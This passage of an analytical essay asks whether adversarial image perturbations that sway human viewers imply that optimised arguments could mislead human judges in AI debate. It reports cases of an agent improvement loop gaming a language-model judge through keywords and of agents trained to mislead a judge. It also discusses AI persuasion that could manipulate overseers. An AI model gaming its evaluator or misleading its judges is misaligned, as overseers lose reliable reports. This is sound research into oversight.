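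The perturbations were nearly invisible, yet on average they shifted activity in the intended direction by 2.7 standard deviations of the sites' normal variation. This is a large shift, since about four standard deviations cover nearly the whole range of a site's responses to ordinary pictures. A picture can therefore look almost unchanged and still have a strong and fairly precise effect deep in a primate's visual system.

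The experiment did not measure what the monkeys perceived or did, so this doesn't show that they saw anything different. The researchers suggest that many states of this part of the brain may correspond to the same percept. If so, the perturbations may have changed activity in ways that don't affect recognition, which would help explain how human judgment can be stable while the underlying neural activity is not. This region also sends signals to other parts of the brain, and a perturbation might affect those parts without changing what an animal sees, but this is still speculation.

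The same work shows that an attacker can have the right kind of surrogate model and still lose most of the attack's precision because of small errors in fitting it. The surrogate predicted stronger and more precise effects than the monkeys showed. To find out why, the researchers replaced the monkeys with simulated sites taken from the surrogate network itself and fitted the surrogate to those. Even with as much fitting data as all of ImageNet, the ratio of intended effect to side effects was five times worse than predicted.

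### How far robust networks agree with people

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether adversarially trained networks classify pictures much as people do, and found large disagreements. They paired up four leading networks of this kind and searched for pictures on which the two networks in a pair confidently disagreed. For example, one network might call a picture a lion and the other a race car. The search ran over the inputs of a program that generates realistic images, so the resulting pictures contained object-like forms and did not look like static.

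This produced 1,008 pictures. Sixty people each judged 168 of them, so ten people saw each picture. With no time limit, they chose between the two networks' labels and said how sure they were. The majority answer of the other nine people predicted a person's choice 85.0 to 86.8 per cent of the time. The targeted networks predicted it 48.6 to 51.3 per cent of the time, no better than chance. The networks did no better on pictures where all ten people agreed, or when people said they were certain.

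The design partly determines these figures. The two networks always disagree, so every human answer matches exactly one of them, and the average over all four networks has to be 50 per cent. One network could still have consistently matched people's answers while the others did not. Reznik and colleagues show by simulation that a network with human-like judgment would have scored about 86 per cent, but none of the four stood out from the rest.

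Pictures that targeted other networks give a fairer measure of general agreement. On those pictures, the four networks predicted people's choices 64.6 to 72.0 per cent of the time. Seventeen further robust networks, not used to make the pictures, agreed with individual participants 67.3 per cent of the time on average, while pairs of participants agreed 81.3 per cent of the time. Networks that resisted attacks better did not agree with people more.

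Networks that disagree with people this much still guided very effective attacks in 2023. Reznik and colleagues argue that an attack needs only partial agreement. Adversarial training constrains a network's answers only in a small neighbourhood around natural photographs, and their search went outside it. This is probably part of the explanation, but the 2023 attack also went well outside that neighbourhood. Its best surrogate was trained against perturbations with a norm of 3, and the strong effects appeared at a norm of 30.

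How the networks were trained may also matter. The four that Reznik and colleagues used in their 2026 test were trained against perturbations with a per-pixel limit of 4 brightness levels, while the best surrogates of 2023 were trained against perturbations with a limit on the total change. Gaziv and colleagues tried both kinds in 2023 and found that networks trained with a per-pixel limit were significantly weaker at steering people towards a chosen label. The surrogates that worked best on people might therefore have done somewhat better in the 2026 test. Reznik and colleagues leave open whether their result extends to other kinds of robustness.

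An attacker who optimizes hard against a surrogate may end up exploiting mistakes that people don't share, and the result will then have no effect on them. But because the surrogate falls so far short of human agreement, the attacker also has a lot of room to find a better one.

### The dispute over fooling images

The two explanations make different assumptions about whether a network that gives a picture a strange label has picked up something people can also see or a pattern that means nothing to them. Psychologists have argued over this using *fooling images*. A program makes these without a starting photograph, by evolving an abstract pattern until a network confidently gives it a label such as "bagel" or "pinwheel".

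Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people 48 such patterns and asked them to guess which of two labels the network had given each one. The wrong label was drawn at random from the other 47. People picked the network's label 74 per cent of the time, and 98 per cent of participants did better than chance. Most participants still beat chance when the wrong label was the network's second-ranked label, when they had to pick from all 48 labels, and when the question was "What is this?" Zhou and Firestone concluded that people and networks share at least some of the features they use to match pictures to labels.

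Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the same data and ran five new experiments. They first objected to measuring agreement by counting the participants who beat chance. With 48 labels, a person beats chance by matching the network on 2 pictures out of 48, and by this method about 45 per cent of blindfolded participants would count as agreeing with the network. Average agreement in the 48-label experiments was about 10 per cent, well above the 2 per cent expected from guessing, but none of the 335 participants agreed with the network on half or more of the pictures.

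They also argued that people had succeeded by elimination. One of the patterns is a bright orange curve that the network calls a volcano. If the other labels on offer are random, an orange curve fits "volcano" best. Dujmović and colleagues offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" instead, which fit an orange curve about as well, and did the same for nine other pictures. Agreement fell almost to chance, although the network had preferred its own label to all 999 others. Several choices of this kind change the answer:

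| Design choice | Version with more agreement | Version with less agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What to count, with 48 labels | Participants above chance: 88 per cent | Average agreement: 10 per cent (chance: 2) |
| Wrong labels on offer | Picked at random: 49.8 per cent (chance: 25) | Picked to share visible features with the pattern: 28.5 per cent (chance: 25) |
| Which pattern represents a category | The one people find most like it: well above chance | The one people find least like it: below chance |
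| What the fooled network trained on | Photographs: 26 per cent (chance: 10) | Handwritten digits: close to chance |

Some of these choices favour the sceptics as clearly as the original ones favoured Zhou and Firestone. If people first pick out the patterns that look least like a penguin or a volcano, we should expect other people not to see one. Results are more informative when nobody selected the pictures for looking wrong. Dujmović and colleagues generated new static-like images with a standard method. People matched them to the network's labels at chance, and did not do reliably better on any single image. The team also tested patterns that nearly all of ten networks labelled the same way. When the alternative labels were plausible, people agreed with the networks slightly less often than chance. Using an ensemble therefore doesn't guarantee transfer to people, because standard networks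 can share biases that people don't have.

The two teams also disagree about why people don't respond to the changes that fool networks. Zhou and Firestone suspect that in the faintest cases, such as the panda that a network labels a gibbon, the limits of the eye are responsible, and the way people recognise animals may have little to do with it. Dujmović and colleagues reply that networks also fail when someone changes an object's colour or turns it to an unusual angle, changes that people see but ignore. Both are probably right about the cases they choose. We can't learn anything about human judgment from a perturbation too faint for a screen to display. But if a change of colour fools only the network, then people and networks use visible evidence differently.

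On balance, the evidence favours the view that standard networks are poor surrogates for human vision. People do pick up some of what these networks respond to, mostly colours and simple shapes. This is enough to guide a choice when the picture doesn't clearly favour one answer, but rarely enough to make people see the object the network identifies.

### A mistake, or a different picture?

Calling people susceptible suggests that they make mistakes, but the responses behind the largest effects may not be mistakes. Adding two strokes to a 3 can turn it into an 8, and a reader who then says "8" has read the digit correctly, however small the change was. Similarly, if an attack alters a photograph of a dog so that most people call it a bird, they may be describing the altered image correctly.

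Gaziv and colleagues count an answer as changed if it differs from the label of the original photograph, which is reasonable for measuring how far an attack can move people. But the surrogate appears to have worked by adding things that people recognise. When the attack aimed at two animals at once, the pictures often combined recognisable features of both. The viewing-time results in the supplement also suggest this. With a norm of 20, people changed their answers about as often when they saw the picture for 800 milliseconds as when they saw it for 200. If the effect came from haste, it should shrink as people get longer to look. An effect that stays the same is better evidence of control over what people see than one that shrinks, but it is also a reason to think that people are correctly reporting a picture that has changed.

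Zhou and Firestone point out that a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog, and people easily tell the two apart. A network that must always pick a label cannot express this difference, and neither can a person who must pick the more cat-like of two omelettes. Choosing "bird" from nine animals is more serious, since the original animal was also an option, but participants still could not answer "a dog with odd markings".

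Whether people made a mistake also depends on the question. A person who says "bird" may be right about what the picture shows but wrong about what was in front of the camera. Anyone who relies on photographs as evidence cares about what was in front of the camera, so a small change that reliably alters viewers' answers is dangerous even if nothing is wrong with their eyesight.

This problem mostly goes away for the smallest changes to an image. Veerabadran and colleagues point out that a change of two brightness levels can hardly turn a picture of an omelette into a true picture of a cat. But the measured effect on people is very small when the picture clearly still shows the same thing, and the very large effects come from pictures that may have become pictures of something else.

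### What a small effect can establish

An experiment with a surrogate measures how people respond to the particular perturbations that the surrogate suggested. Susceptibility, in the sense that matters for security, is how people would respond to the most effective perturbation of that size. The two are related by

$$\text{effect}(\delta_{\text{surrogate}}) \;\le\; \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \,\le\, \varepsilon} \text{effect}(\delta)$$

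The left side is what the experimenters observe, apart from sampling error, and the right side is what an ideal attacker could achieve, with size measured as in the experiment. The ideal attacker could always use the surrogate's perturbation, so the right side can't be smaller, and the measured effect is a *lower bound* on susceptibility. Gaziv and colleagues describe their own figures as lower bounds because their networks are imperfect models of the brain.

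Reznik and colleagues' comparison suggests that the bound could be loose. Their four networks did noticeably better on pictures that targeted other networks than on pictures that targeted them, so an experimenter who had only the first kind would have overestimated the robustness of all four. People have nearly always been tested in this easier way, on pictures that targeted networks. Reznik and colleagues mention an earlier suggestion that each person's visual system may have its own weaknesses, which have stayed hidden because it is so hard to aim an attack at one individual.

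However, a lower bound doesn't show how far above it the true value lies. If people follow a perturbation 52 per cent of the time, the best perturbation of that size might achieve 90 per cent, or 53. Either is consistent with the measurement, so the measurement is no reason to expect the larger number. People who warn about human judgment sometimes make this mistake, treating a small effect as evidence of a big one. The same caution applies when a language model stands in for a human judge. We can't conclude that people are safe because some tricks fail on them, or that better tricks exist because some work slightly.

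The large effect found in 2023 was measured with a better surrogate and larger perturbations. It is uncertain whether a better surrogate would also reveal a large effect at ε = 2 to 16, and the performance of robust networks gives only a rough indication. The four that Reznik and colleagues tested lost between 17 and 29 percentage points of accuracy under attacks with ε = 4. But these networks had to choose among 1,000 labels, many of them for closely related breeds and species, which makes mistakes easier to cause. People also needed about twice the perturbation that a robust network did in the 2023 experiment. These figures suggest that a better surrogate might produce somewhat more than a 2-point bias at the smaller sizes, but an effect well below the 90 per cent that Gaziv and colleagues reached with a norm of 30. Repeating Experiment 4 with perturbations from an adversarially trained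 network, using the same pictures, sizes and questions, would test this directly.

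## What an adversarial argument would be, and how the inference from images runs

The people in the image experiments answered questions about pictures, whereas a debate judge reads sentences and decides whether a claim is true. Before we can draw conclusions about debate from those experiments, we need to say what would count as an attack on the judge.

An *adversarial argument* is a text selected by optimisation because it makes a judge accept a false conclusion. Optimisation here means any search that tries many texts, or many ways of writing, and keeps the ones that work. The search need not aim to deceive. For example, if a debater in training is defending the wrong answer, the texts that win by misleading the judge are adversarial arguments.

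This definition doesn't limit how much an input can be changed. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) notes that researchers often reserve the term "adversarial example" for a slightly altered version of an input that the system handled correctly, but adopts a broader definition without that restriction. Lepori and Firestone (2022) do the same in *Can You Hear Me Now?* An adversarial argument therefore doesn't have to resemble any honest argument. However, the image experiments are striking mainly because the pictures changed so little, so they are less relevant to an attack that rewrites everything.

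### What the definition leaves out

Many persuasive arguments are not adversarial. Some persuade because they are good. Others persuade by flattering the reader, but the belief they produce is true.

Honest mistakes are harder to separate from adversarial arguments. A mathematician may publish a flawed proof in good faith and convince a referee, and a search could in principle produce the same proof word for word. The two cases differ in how the proof reached the referee, and this changes how often the referee fails. Suppose a referee catches 95 per cent of flawed proofs by honest authors. A search that can test its drafts on the referee, or on a good model of the referee, will submit only drafts with the kind of flaw that the referee misses. If the referee misses the same flaws every time, the 95 per cent rate does not predict how well the referee will do against the search.

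A debater might also reason soundly from false evidence, such as a measurement that nobody made, before a judge who has no way to check it. Taken literally, the definition covers this case, so it needs a narrower reading in which the judge must err in assessing what the text offers. A judge who reasons correctly from a forged measurement needs better access to sources, and better judgment would not help. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) draws a similar line in its instructions for grading a prosecutor's argument about a fixed set of evidence. Under those instructions, an argument misrepresents the evidence if it changes what somebody saw or presents a speculative item as a definite finding, but not if it restates the item accurately and then draws an aggressive inference from it. Adversarial arguments in the narrow sense are like these aggressive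 inferences.

### Four test cases

Suppose a judge has to decide whether a bridge design is safe. The design is unsafe, and someone is running a search for a text that will get the judge to approve it.

The search might try thousands of rewordings of one accurate summary and find that the judge rejects the design after reading most of them but approves it after reading one. The approved version is an adversarial argument, because the search kept it for producing the wrong verdict. This is the closest analogue of the image attack. If two texts mean the same thing and the judge gives them opposite verdicts, we can tell that one verdict is wrong without knowing anything about bridges. Psychologists have long studied such framing effects in people.

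The search might also find that the judge approves more designs when the text includes the phrase "as any independent reviewer would confirm". The phrase adds no evidence, so this also seems to qualify as an adversarial argument, though irrelevance is harder to establish than it looks. A confident tone and the right technical vocabulary tend to accompany competent work, so a judge who gives them a little weight is using real evidence as long as nobody selects for them. Once a search adds the phrase to every report, good or bad, the phrase no longer helps tell them apart, and the judge's sensible habit becomes a weakness. Adversarial perturbations may similarly exploit patterns that are informative in ordinary photographs.

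A long proof is a different case. Suppose a search produces a 300-line calculation with a wrong sign in line 212, placed there because judges tend to miss it. This meets the definition of an adversarial argument, but the judge needs no peculiar weakness to fall for it, because anyone with one afternoon to check 300 lines will leave some unchecked. The judge's mistake is to treat an unfinished check as a finished one; it would be accurate to report "I checked 60 lines and found no error." Experiments on what people see in photographs provide almost no evidence about this mistake, and whether an opponent could find the wrong sign is a question about debate.

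The last case is a short text that overrides judgment altogether. After reading one sentence, the judge would approve any design, even one they were about to reject for reasons they can still state. Such a text would technically meet the definition, but it would work more like a drug than an argument, since the judge doesn't take it as a reason for anything. Nothing in the image experiments resembles this. People who leaned towards "cat" still saw an omelette, and the attacks that made people call a dog a bird gave them something bird-like to look at.

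The image results bear most, if at all, on the reworded summary and the irrelevant phrase, where a feature that should not matter tips a decision. They provide much less evidence about the long proof or the overriding sentence, which people who worry about debate usually have in mind.

### What pictures have and texts lack

Every image attack described so far limits the size of the change, but text has no agreed equivalent. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, point out that two different images can look identical to a person, while two different texts can always be told apart. Counting changed letters doesn't help, because "the design is now safe" and "the design is not safe" differ by one letter but have opposite meanings. Morris and colleagues replace the single distance with four constraints, which an attacker may combine as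 the situation requires. The altered text should keep its meaning, stay grammatical, share most of its characters with the original, and arouse no suspicion. Their examples alter Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Replacing "summer's" with "winter's" changes the meaning. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning and the grammar, but would make a reader suspect tampering.

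The results depend heavily on the choice of constraint. Morris and colleagues examined two leading attacks that swap words for synonyms until a program that sorts reviews into positive and negative changes its answer. They asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 4 meant "agree". The average was 3.28 for one attack and 2.70 for the other. One attack turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The program classified the new version as negative, and it is hard to say that was wrong. When the researchers tightened one of the attacks until people agreed that the meaning survived and a checker found the grammar sound, its success rate fell from over 80 per cent to under 20 per cent. Most of the program's apparent weakness therefore came from changes that damaged the meaning or grammar. *Preserving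 Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) adds that there is no commonly accepted way to measure whether two sentences mean the same, and it uses human annotators to recount the successes.

Second, an image attacker has a label that stays the same, at least while the change is small. With arguments, the label splits into two parts. One is whether the conclusion is true, and this is even more secure than the label of a photograph. The number 9,991 is 97 times 103, so it isn't prime, and no text about it can change that. The other is what a careful reader should conclude from the text, and a single word can change it. An honest argument can also make a false conclusion reasonable to accept, when the evidence happens to be misleading. To show that an argument is adversarial, an experimenter therefore needs to know both that the conclusion is false and that the text gives no good reason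 to believe it. The experimenter may know neither of these on the questions for which people want debate.

Image attackers can also follow smooth gradients, because pixel values can change by small amounts. Words can't be adjusted this way, so attacks on text have to swap whole words and test the effect. This makes each text harder to attack, but it gives a judge little lasting protection, because debate training can adjust the debaters' weights smoothly using only the judge's verdicts.

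### Speech, between perception and language

Speech is a useful intermediate case because a listener has to both perceive sounds and work out a sentence. In *A Surprising Density of Illusionable Natural Speech*, Guan and Valiant (2019) used the *McGurk effect*, in which the sight of a speaker's lips changes what a listener hears. They dubbed the unaltered sound recording over a video of the speaker saying something else.

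They drew 200 common words from old novels, found 147 that contained vulnerable sounds, and played these to 20 people. Listeners misheard 10.0 per cent of the words with the sound alone and 24.8 per cent with the misleading video. The researchers then made videos for short sentences from *Little Women*, choosing ones they expected to work, and tested them online on about 1,200 people who followed the instructions. Errors rose from 13.4 per cent with the original videos to 32.8 per cent with the misleading ones. "I can't bear saints" became "I can't wear skates", and "Of course that settled it" became "Of course Max settled it". But listeners often noticed that something was off. Even those who heard the sentence correctly reported an average uncertainty of 42.9 per cent, compared with 19.4 per cent for the original videos.

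These errors are larger than the biases in the omelette experiments, and they occur when there is a right answer. But Guan and Valiant say that their illusions are not strictly the human version of adversarial examples. A mismatched video isn't close to anything people normally encounter, and it is sensible for listeners to use lip movements to interpret speech. The failure also concerns which words people hear, so somebody who mishears an instruction and then acts on it sensibly is reasoning soundly from false evidence.

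Another result from the same study matters more for arguments. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model that used only which vulnerable sounds a word contained and whether they came at the beginning, middle or end. For words left out of the fitting, the model's predictions correlated with the measured effect at 0.57. An attacker can evidently predict some human errors with a very crude surrogate model, as long as it was fitted to people's answers.

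There is also the opposite kind of adversarial speech, which a machine recognises and people supposedly can't understand. Lepori and Firestone tested clips that a program had optimised for one speech-recognition system and that earlier researchers had called unintelligible to people. When listeners had to write down what they heard, they got 0.6 per cent of the clips right after one hearing. They did far better when they had to choose between two answers, where guessing would give 50 per cent. They could tell a clip from the same clip played backwards 70.6 per cent of the time. After hearing the garbled beginning of a saying, such as "It is no use crying over spilled", they picked the right last word 67.6 per cent of the time. They also solved 64.6 per cent of garbled sums such as "six minus two".

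As with the omelettes, a forced choice revealed something that free description had missed. A study of adversarial arguments might likewise find no effect on people because its test was too insensitive. But the listeners were recovering a message that the clips really contained, so their sharing this ability with the machine is no evidence that they also share its mistakes.

### The argument from fallibility

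One inference from adversarial images to adversarial arguments starts from the fact that people make some mistakes. It then uses the geometry of high-dimensional spaces to show that where there are some errors, there must be errors nearby. This inference does not use the experiments on people.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, worked this out for images. Take a correctly labelled picture and add an independent random number to every pixel value, with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $\mu$ be the share of these noisy versions that the classifier gets wrong. If a flat boundary separates the right answers from the wrong ones, the distance from the clean picture to the nearest error is

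$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is the point on the standard bell curve with a share $\mu$ of the curve below it. For an error rate of 1 per cent this point is −2.33. With $\sigma$ = 0.1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the nearest error is therefore about 0.23 away.

A small colour picture of the kind they used has 3,072 values, so the total size of the noise is typically $0.1 \times \sqrt{3072}$, or about 5.54. The nearest error is more than 20 times closer than that, because random noise spreads over thousands of directions and only one of them leads straight to the boundary. The noise moves the picture about 0.1 in that direction, and one time in a hundred it moves the picture far enough to cross. An attacker can put the whole change into that direction, so a much smaller change is enough.

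The boundaries of real networks aren't flat, but when Ford and colleagues searched for the nearest errors of several networks, they found them at roughly the distances the formula predicts. They also applied a theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, that holds for a boundary of any shape. If a classifier gets at least a share $\mu$ of the noisy pictures wrong, then at least half of the noisy pictures lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. The theorem doesn't limit how far the clean picture can be from an error.

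The argument is strong because nothing in its mathematics is specific to neural networks. It doesn't depend on a surrogate model, transfer, or any similarity between brains and machines. Guan and Valiant end with a similar conjecture, that some such vulnerability may be inherent to every complex system that learns from limited data about a high-dimensional world. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) raises the possibility that even superintelligent systems could not avoid it.

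The theorem fits people less well than it fits networks. It requires that a classifier always get a given picture right or always get it wrong, but some human errors are lapses, in which a person presses the wrong button on a picture they would get right the next time. The theorem applies only to the errors people would repeat. If all of somebody's errors were lapses, their error rate would imply nothing about nearby pictures.

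To apply the argument to texts, we need an equivalent of noise. Variation between drafts is a better candidate than random typing errors, which leave the argument either readable or ruined. We can suppose that many writers make the same case for the same false conclusion, and that their drafts differ in 1,000 independent two-way choices about wording, order and emphasis. Two drafts are close if they differ in few of these choices. Because the conclusion is false in every draft, any draft that convinces the judge is an error.

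A similar theorem holds for lists of two-way choices. If 1 per cent of drafts would convince the judge, at least half of all drafts are within about 37 changes of a convincing one, while two random drafts differ in about 500 places. Even if only one draft in a billion would convince the judge, at least half are still within about 95 changes of a convincing one.

This result depends on assumptions that real arguments may not meet. The choices in a text aren't independent or equally important. A few, such as whether to mention that the bridge failed a load test, may settle the verdict, while hundreds of others make no difference. Most importantly, the calculation assumes that some drafts succeed. No draft will convince an attentive adult that two and two make five, so the calculation implies nothing about that case. The dispute is over whether careful judges would accept false conclusions in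 some small share of cases, on the questions that matter. The geometry implies that errors are nearby if judges make them repeatably at some small rate, but it can't establish that they do.

An error can also exist without anyone being able to find it. If one draft in a hundred works, an attacker can write a few hundred and doesn't need the theorem. If one in a billion works, a convincing draft is still only 95 changes away, but this helps little if the attacker doesn't know which 95 to make. Even for networks, as Ford and colleagues note, nobody knows a fast general method for computing the exact distance to the nearest error. Attackers succeed in practice because they can use gradients to choose a good direction, and a human judge provides no gradient.

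Experiments with machine judges show that a search can find a judge's weaknesses without being told what they are. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic improvement loop for AI agents that took its scores from a language model. The model gave higher scores for certain keywords, and the loop learned to exploit this without being directed to, because imitating that wording was easier than doing the task more precisely. The score rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) trained agents to mislead a judge that decided which of two actions was better. Unaided, the judge was right 65 per cent of the time. Its accuracy fell to 38 per cent when the misleading agent faced one kind of opponent, but was about 85 per cent with two others. Unlike human judges, however, these judges answered as often as the search required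 and never became suspicious.

### The argument from shared learning

A second argument starts from the usual explanation of transfer, which is that networks trained on similar photographs learn similar patterns, and human vision seems to share a few of them. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they should learn much of what people respond to in text. An argument optimised against a language model might therefore work on people too.

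There is good reason to expect stronger transfer for language than for vision. The image networks learned from labeled photographs, but people don't learn to see that way. A language model learns to predict what people write, including their errors, such as bad inferences that convinced them, slogans that caught on, and replies that conceded a point too easily. A model that predicts this writing well must in some way represent which bad arguments succeed. The surrogate judge proposed for debate would be even closer to human judgment, because it would learn directly from human verdicts. In the image attacks, a better surrogate made a very large difference.

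The doubtful premise is that an attack on the model would exploit the weaknesses it shares with people. A model can represent human errors and still have many errors of its own, and nothing makes a search favour the shared ones. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* observes that an optimiser tends to exploit the region where the judge departs from the real task, because points are easiest to gain there. The paper also reports a failed attempt to repair a judge through six rounds of changes to its instructions, checked against 54 software projects that experts had rated. Some of the easy points may come from errors that people also make. But a keyword that raises a language model's score may have no effect on a human reader, much as many patterns that fool ten image networks at once mean nothing to people.

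Direct tests of text attacks on people seem to support the doubters. *SemAttack* (2022) altered texts until language models misread them, then showed the altered versions to people. On English reviews, people were right 93.9 per cent of the time, about 2 points less than on the originals. On Chinese news, the figures were 93.7 and 94.0 per cent. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) also found a drop of only 2 points on film reviews.

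These results are weaker than they look. The attackers designed their methods to produce texts that people would still read correctly, so it is no surprise that people did. The tests were also small. With 50 clean and 50 altered sentences in each language, a gap of 2 percentage points amounts to about one sentence. Participants labelled reviews that were mostly clear, so the tests could detect reversals but would miss a bias. Nobody showed people two versions of a lukewarm review, altered in opposite directions, and asked which was more favourable.

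Lepori and Firestone suggest another test of this kind. Programs that decide whether one sentence follows from another often rely on superficial cues. Earlier research concluded that such cues probably don't explain people's errors on the same task. Lepori and Firestone reply that people might use the cues if they had less time or couldn't reread the sentences. If so, people and programs share some shortcuts in language as well as in vision. But the effect would again appear under hurried conditions, and a judge in a debate can usually reread.

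On present evidence, shared learning makes it plausible that some tricks would transfer from a language model to people. It is not enough to estimate how many would, or how strongly they would affect a reader who is paying attention.

### The argument from analogy

The warning is usually made more loosely. In the talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the 2018 experiment, says that one of his biggest medium-term fears about AI is the targeted manipulation of people. He describes scrolling through Twitter for two hours, held there by a simple algorithm that only rearranges other people's posts. He thinks he would have no chance against a system that generated video, sound and text for his particular brain. He then presents the image results as a possible sign that such control over a neural system can exist.

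During the talk he shows the audience two versions of a picture and asks which looks more like a cat. He estimates that about 50 per cent more people raise their hands for the version perturbed towards "cat", which would be a split of 60 to 40. This is a good demonstration but poor evidence, since people in a lecture hall can see each other's hands and he shows them only one pair of pictures.

Sohl-Dickstein hedges his conclusion, saying that some of the manipulation that works on networks transfers "to some degree" and that the brain "may be" susceptible to similar things. Read this way, the analogy is reasonable. Many people would have said with confidence that perturbations computed on networks could not affect what a person sees in a picture when there is no time limit on looking at it. They would have been wrong, so they should be less confident when they say the same about human judgment.

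AI safety researchers have debated a broader version of the analogy, which covers values and moral reasoning as well as beliefs. Its defenders think human judgment may be reliable only in a small range of familiar situations. An AI system searching for whatever people most approve of could then move outside that range without anyone intending it, and might produce philosophical arguments that are wrong but extremely convincing.

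One objection is that people have slow, explicit reasoning as well as quick intuition, and some sense of what they know, so they should be able to notice when an argument is leading them to an odd conclusion. The defenders answer that the two systems check each other, but not reliably. Both can err in the same direction, as they do when someone wants a conclusion to be true, and strong confidence in one can override the other. The defenders think this check is good enough against most attempts by other people to mislead, but may fail against a much stronger search for misleading arguments.

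The sceptics' best reply is that explicit human reasoning generalises much further than image networks do. The networks fail on pictures almost identical to the ones they learned from, while human reasoning has worked in situations completely unlike those in which it evolved, including most of mathematics and science. A system that generalises so far probably does not have errors close to everything it gets right. Defenders of the analogy can answer that science took a long time and relied on many people correcting one another, advantages that a single judge lacks. That is true, but it makes the analogy less direct by conceding that the outcome depends on the conditions under which people reason.

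A sceptic might also ask what the analogy adds to the familiar fact that people sometimes behave badly. Most usefully, it adds a claim about the density of failures of judgment among possible cases. On the ordinary view, these failures are like software bugs, rare and confined to odd cases. If the analogy holds, they are everywhere just outside familiar cases. The experiments with photographs so far don't settle which view is right about people, since they give only lower bounds on the density. Nobody has measured it for arguments.

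One part of the defenders' case is a serious reason for concern about persuasion, and it doesn't depend on whether image attacks work on people. It is easy to measure whether somebody has accepted a claim, so a system that tries to manipulate people has a clear target to optimise. Protecting people is harder to turn into a training objective, because nobody has a reliable test that separates manipulation from useful information.

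The analogy is weakest where it moves from perception to reasoning. A perturbed image affects how people perceive it, whereas the reader of a misleading argument perceives every word correctly and goes wrong, if at all, in deciding what follows. A bias in perception shows that people can't detect every influence on their choices, but not that they would miss a bad inference spelled out in front of them.

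### How far should the image results move us?

We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much one piece of evidence should change an opinion. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that a competent search could regularly find arguments that lead careful judges to false conclusions, and let $E$ be the finding that image perturbations slightly bias people's choices. Nobody has measured the probabilities involved, so the numbers that follow are invented to show the method.

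Suppose that $E$ would have had a probability of 0.6 if $H$ were true and 0.5 if it were false. Someone who began at 50 per cent should then move to

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.5}{0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.30}{0.55} \approx 0.55$$

or about 55 per cent. Someone who began at 10 per cent should move to about 12.

The change is small because the two probabilities are close together. Even if careful judgment were very hard to exploit, a slight bias between two nearly identical omelette images would not be very surprising, because any overlap between human and machine vision, however small, would show up in a large enough experiment. The finding is still slightly more likely if $H$ is true, because a mind that picks up stray statistical patterns in one domain may do so in others.

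A larger change in belief requires a result that would be surprising if careful judgment were robust. If the smallest perturbations regularly made people with plenty of time name the wrong object, the probability of that result under robust judgment might be 0.1 instead of 0.5. If the probability under non-robust judgment stayed at 0.6, a person who began at 50 per cent would move to about 86 per cent. A link between the two domains would also help. Researchers could test whether the people most swayed by perturbed images are also most swayed by optimised arguments, or whether training changes that make a model a better surrogate for human vision also make it a better surrogate for human judgment. If they found neither, the two probabilities should be even closer together than 0.6 and 0.5.

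Repeating the omelette experiment would not have the same effect. Five results with a ratio of 1.2 each would multiply to about 2.5 only if they were independent, which would take someone from 50 to about 71 per cent. They aren't independent, because once we know that perturbations bias people's choices between pictures, we expect a similar experiment to find the same bias, whether or not anyone can build an adversarial argument.

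## Whether deliberation removes the effect

The people who mistook cats for dogs in 2018 saw each picture for about a sixteenth of a second, while a debate judge can wait until the next morning to decide. *Deliberation*, meaning judgment with time to reread, check, recall knowledge and consider objections, may therefore remove the effect. But the image experiments are weak evidence for this, because most of the benefit of extra viewing time doesn't come from deliberation.

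### What extra time adds

A person with more time can gain several different things, and only some of them matter in both seeing and reasoning:

| What time adds | Looking at a picture | Judging an argument |
|---|---|---|
| Longer input | The eyes move around and take in more detail | Rereading, though the reader has already seen every word |
| Feedback in the visual cortex | Later stages of processing influence earlier ones | No clear counterpart |
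| Stored knowledge | What cats look like, and where one finds them | Facts, and memories of similar claims |
| Explicit checking | Little to check, since people don't recognise a cat by working through steps | Redoing a sum, looking for a counterexample |
| Outside help | Another viewer, or the original photograph | Sources, experts, an opponent |

The brief exposure and the mask in the 2018 experiment mainly removed longer input and feedback, which have the weakest counterparts in reasoning. If the effect had vanished completely when people could look for longer, we would have learned that vision recovers from a bad glimpse, but little about whether someone who rereads a bad argument finds the flaw. Explicit checking is probably a judge's best protection, and it plays almost no part in recognising animals.

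One result from 2018 comes closer to isolating the effect of thought, because everyone had the same brief input. In the condition where neither button was correct, Elsayed and colleagues divided the answers into thirds by speed. The perturbation significantly biased the quick answers but not the slow ones. Extra thought may not explain the difference, because the experiment didn't assign people to answer quickly or slowly. A weak perturbation may have left them undecided, which would produce both slow answers and little bias.

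### Why unhurried viewers resisted

Elsayed and colleagues believed their pictures fooled hurried viewers but not unhurried ones, and offered two explanations. One is that people with enough time are robust, because the feedback and sideways connections in the visual cortex correct a misleading first impression. The other is that unhurried people remain highly vulnerable, but to perturbations that an attack would miss if it were computed on networks without such connections.

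Both explanations fit every picture in the 2018 experiment. An attack computed on a surrogate that modelled the feedback well could distinguish them. If people are robust, that attack should also fail on unhurried viewers, and if the surrogates were at fault, it should succeed. The difference matters to anyone who hopes that giving judges more time will make them safe, because under the second explanation they would still be vulnerable to a better attack.

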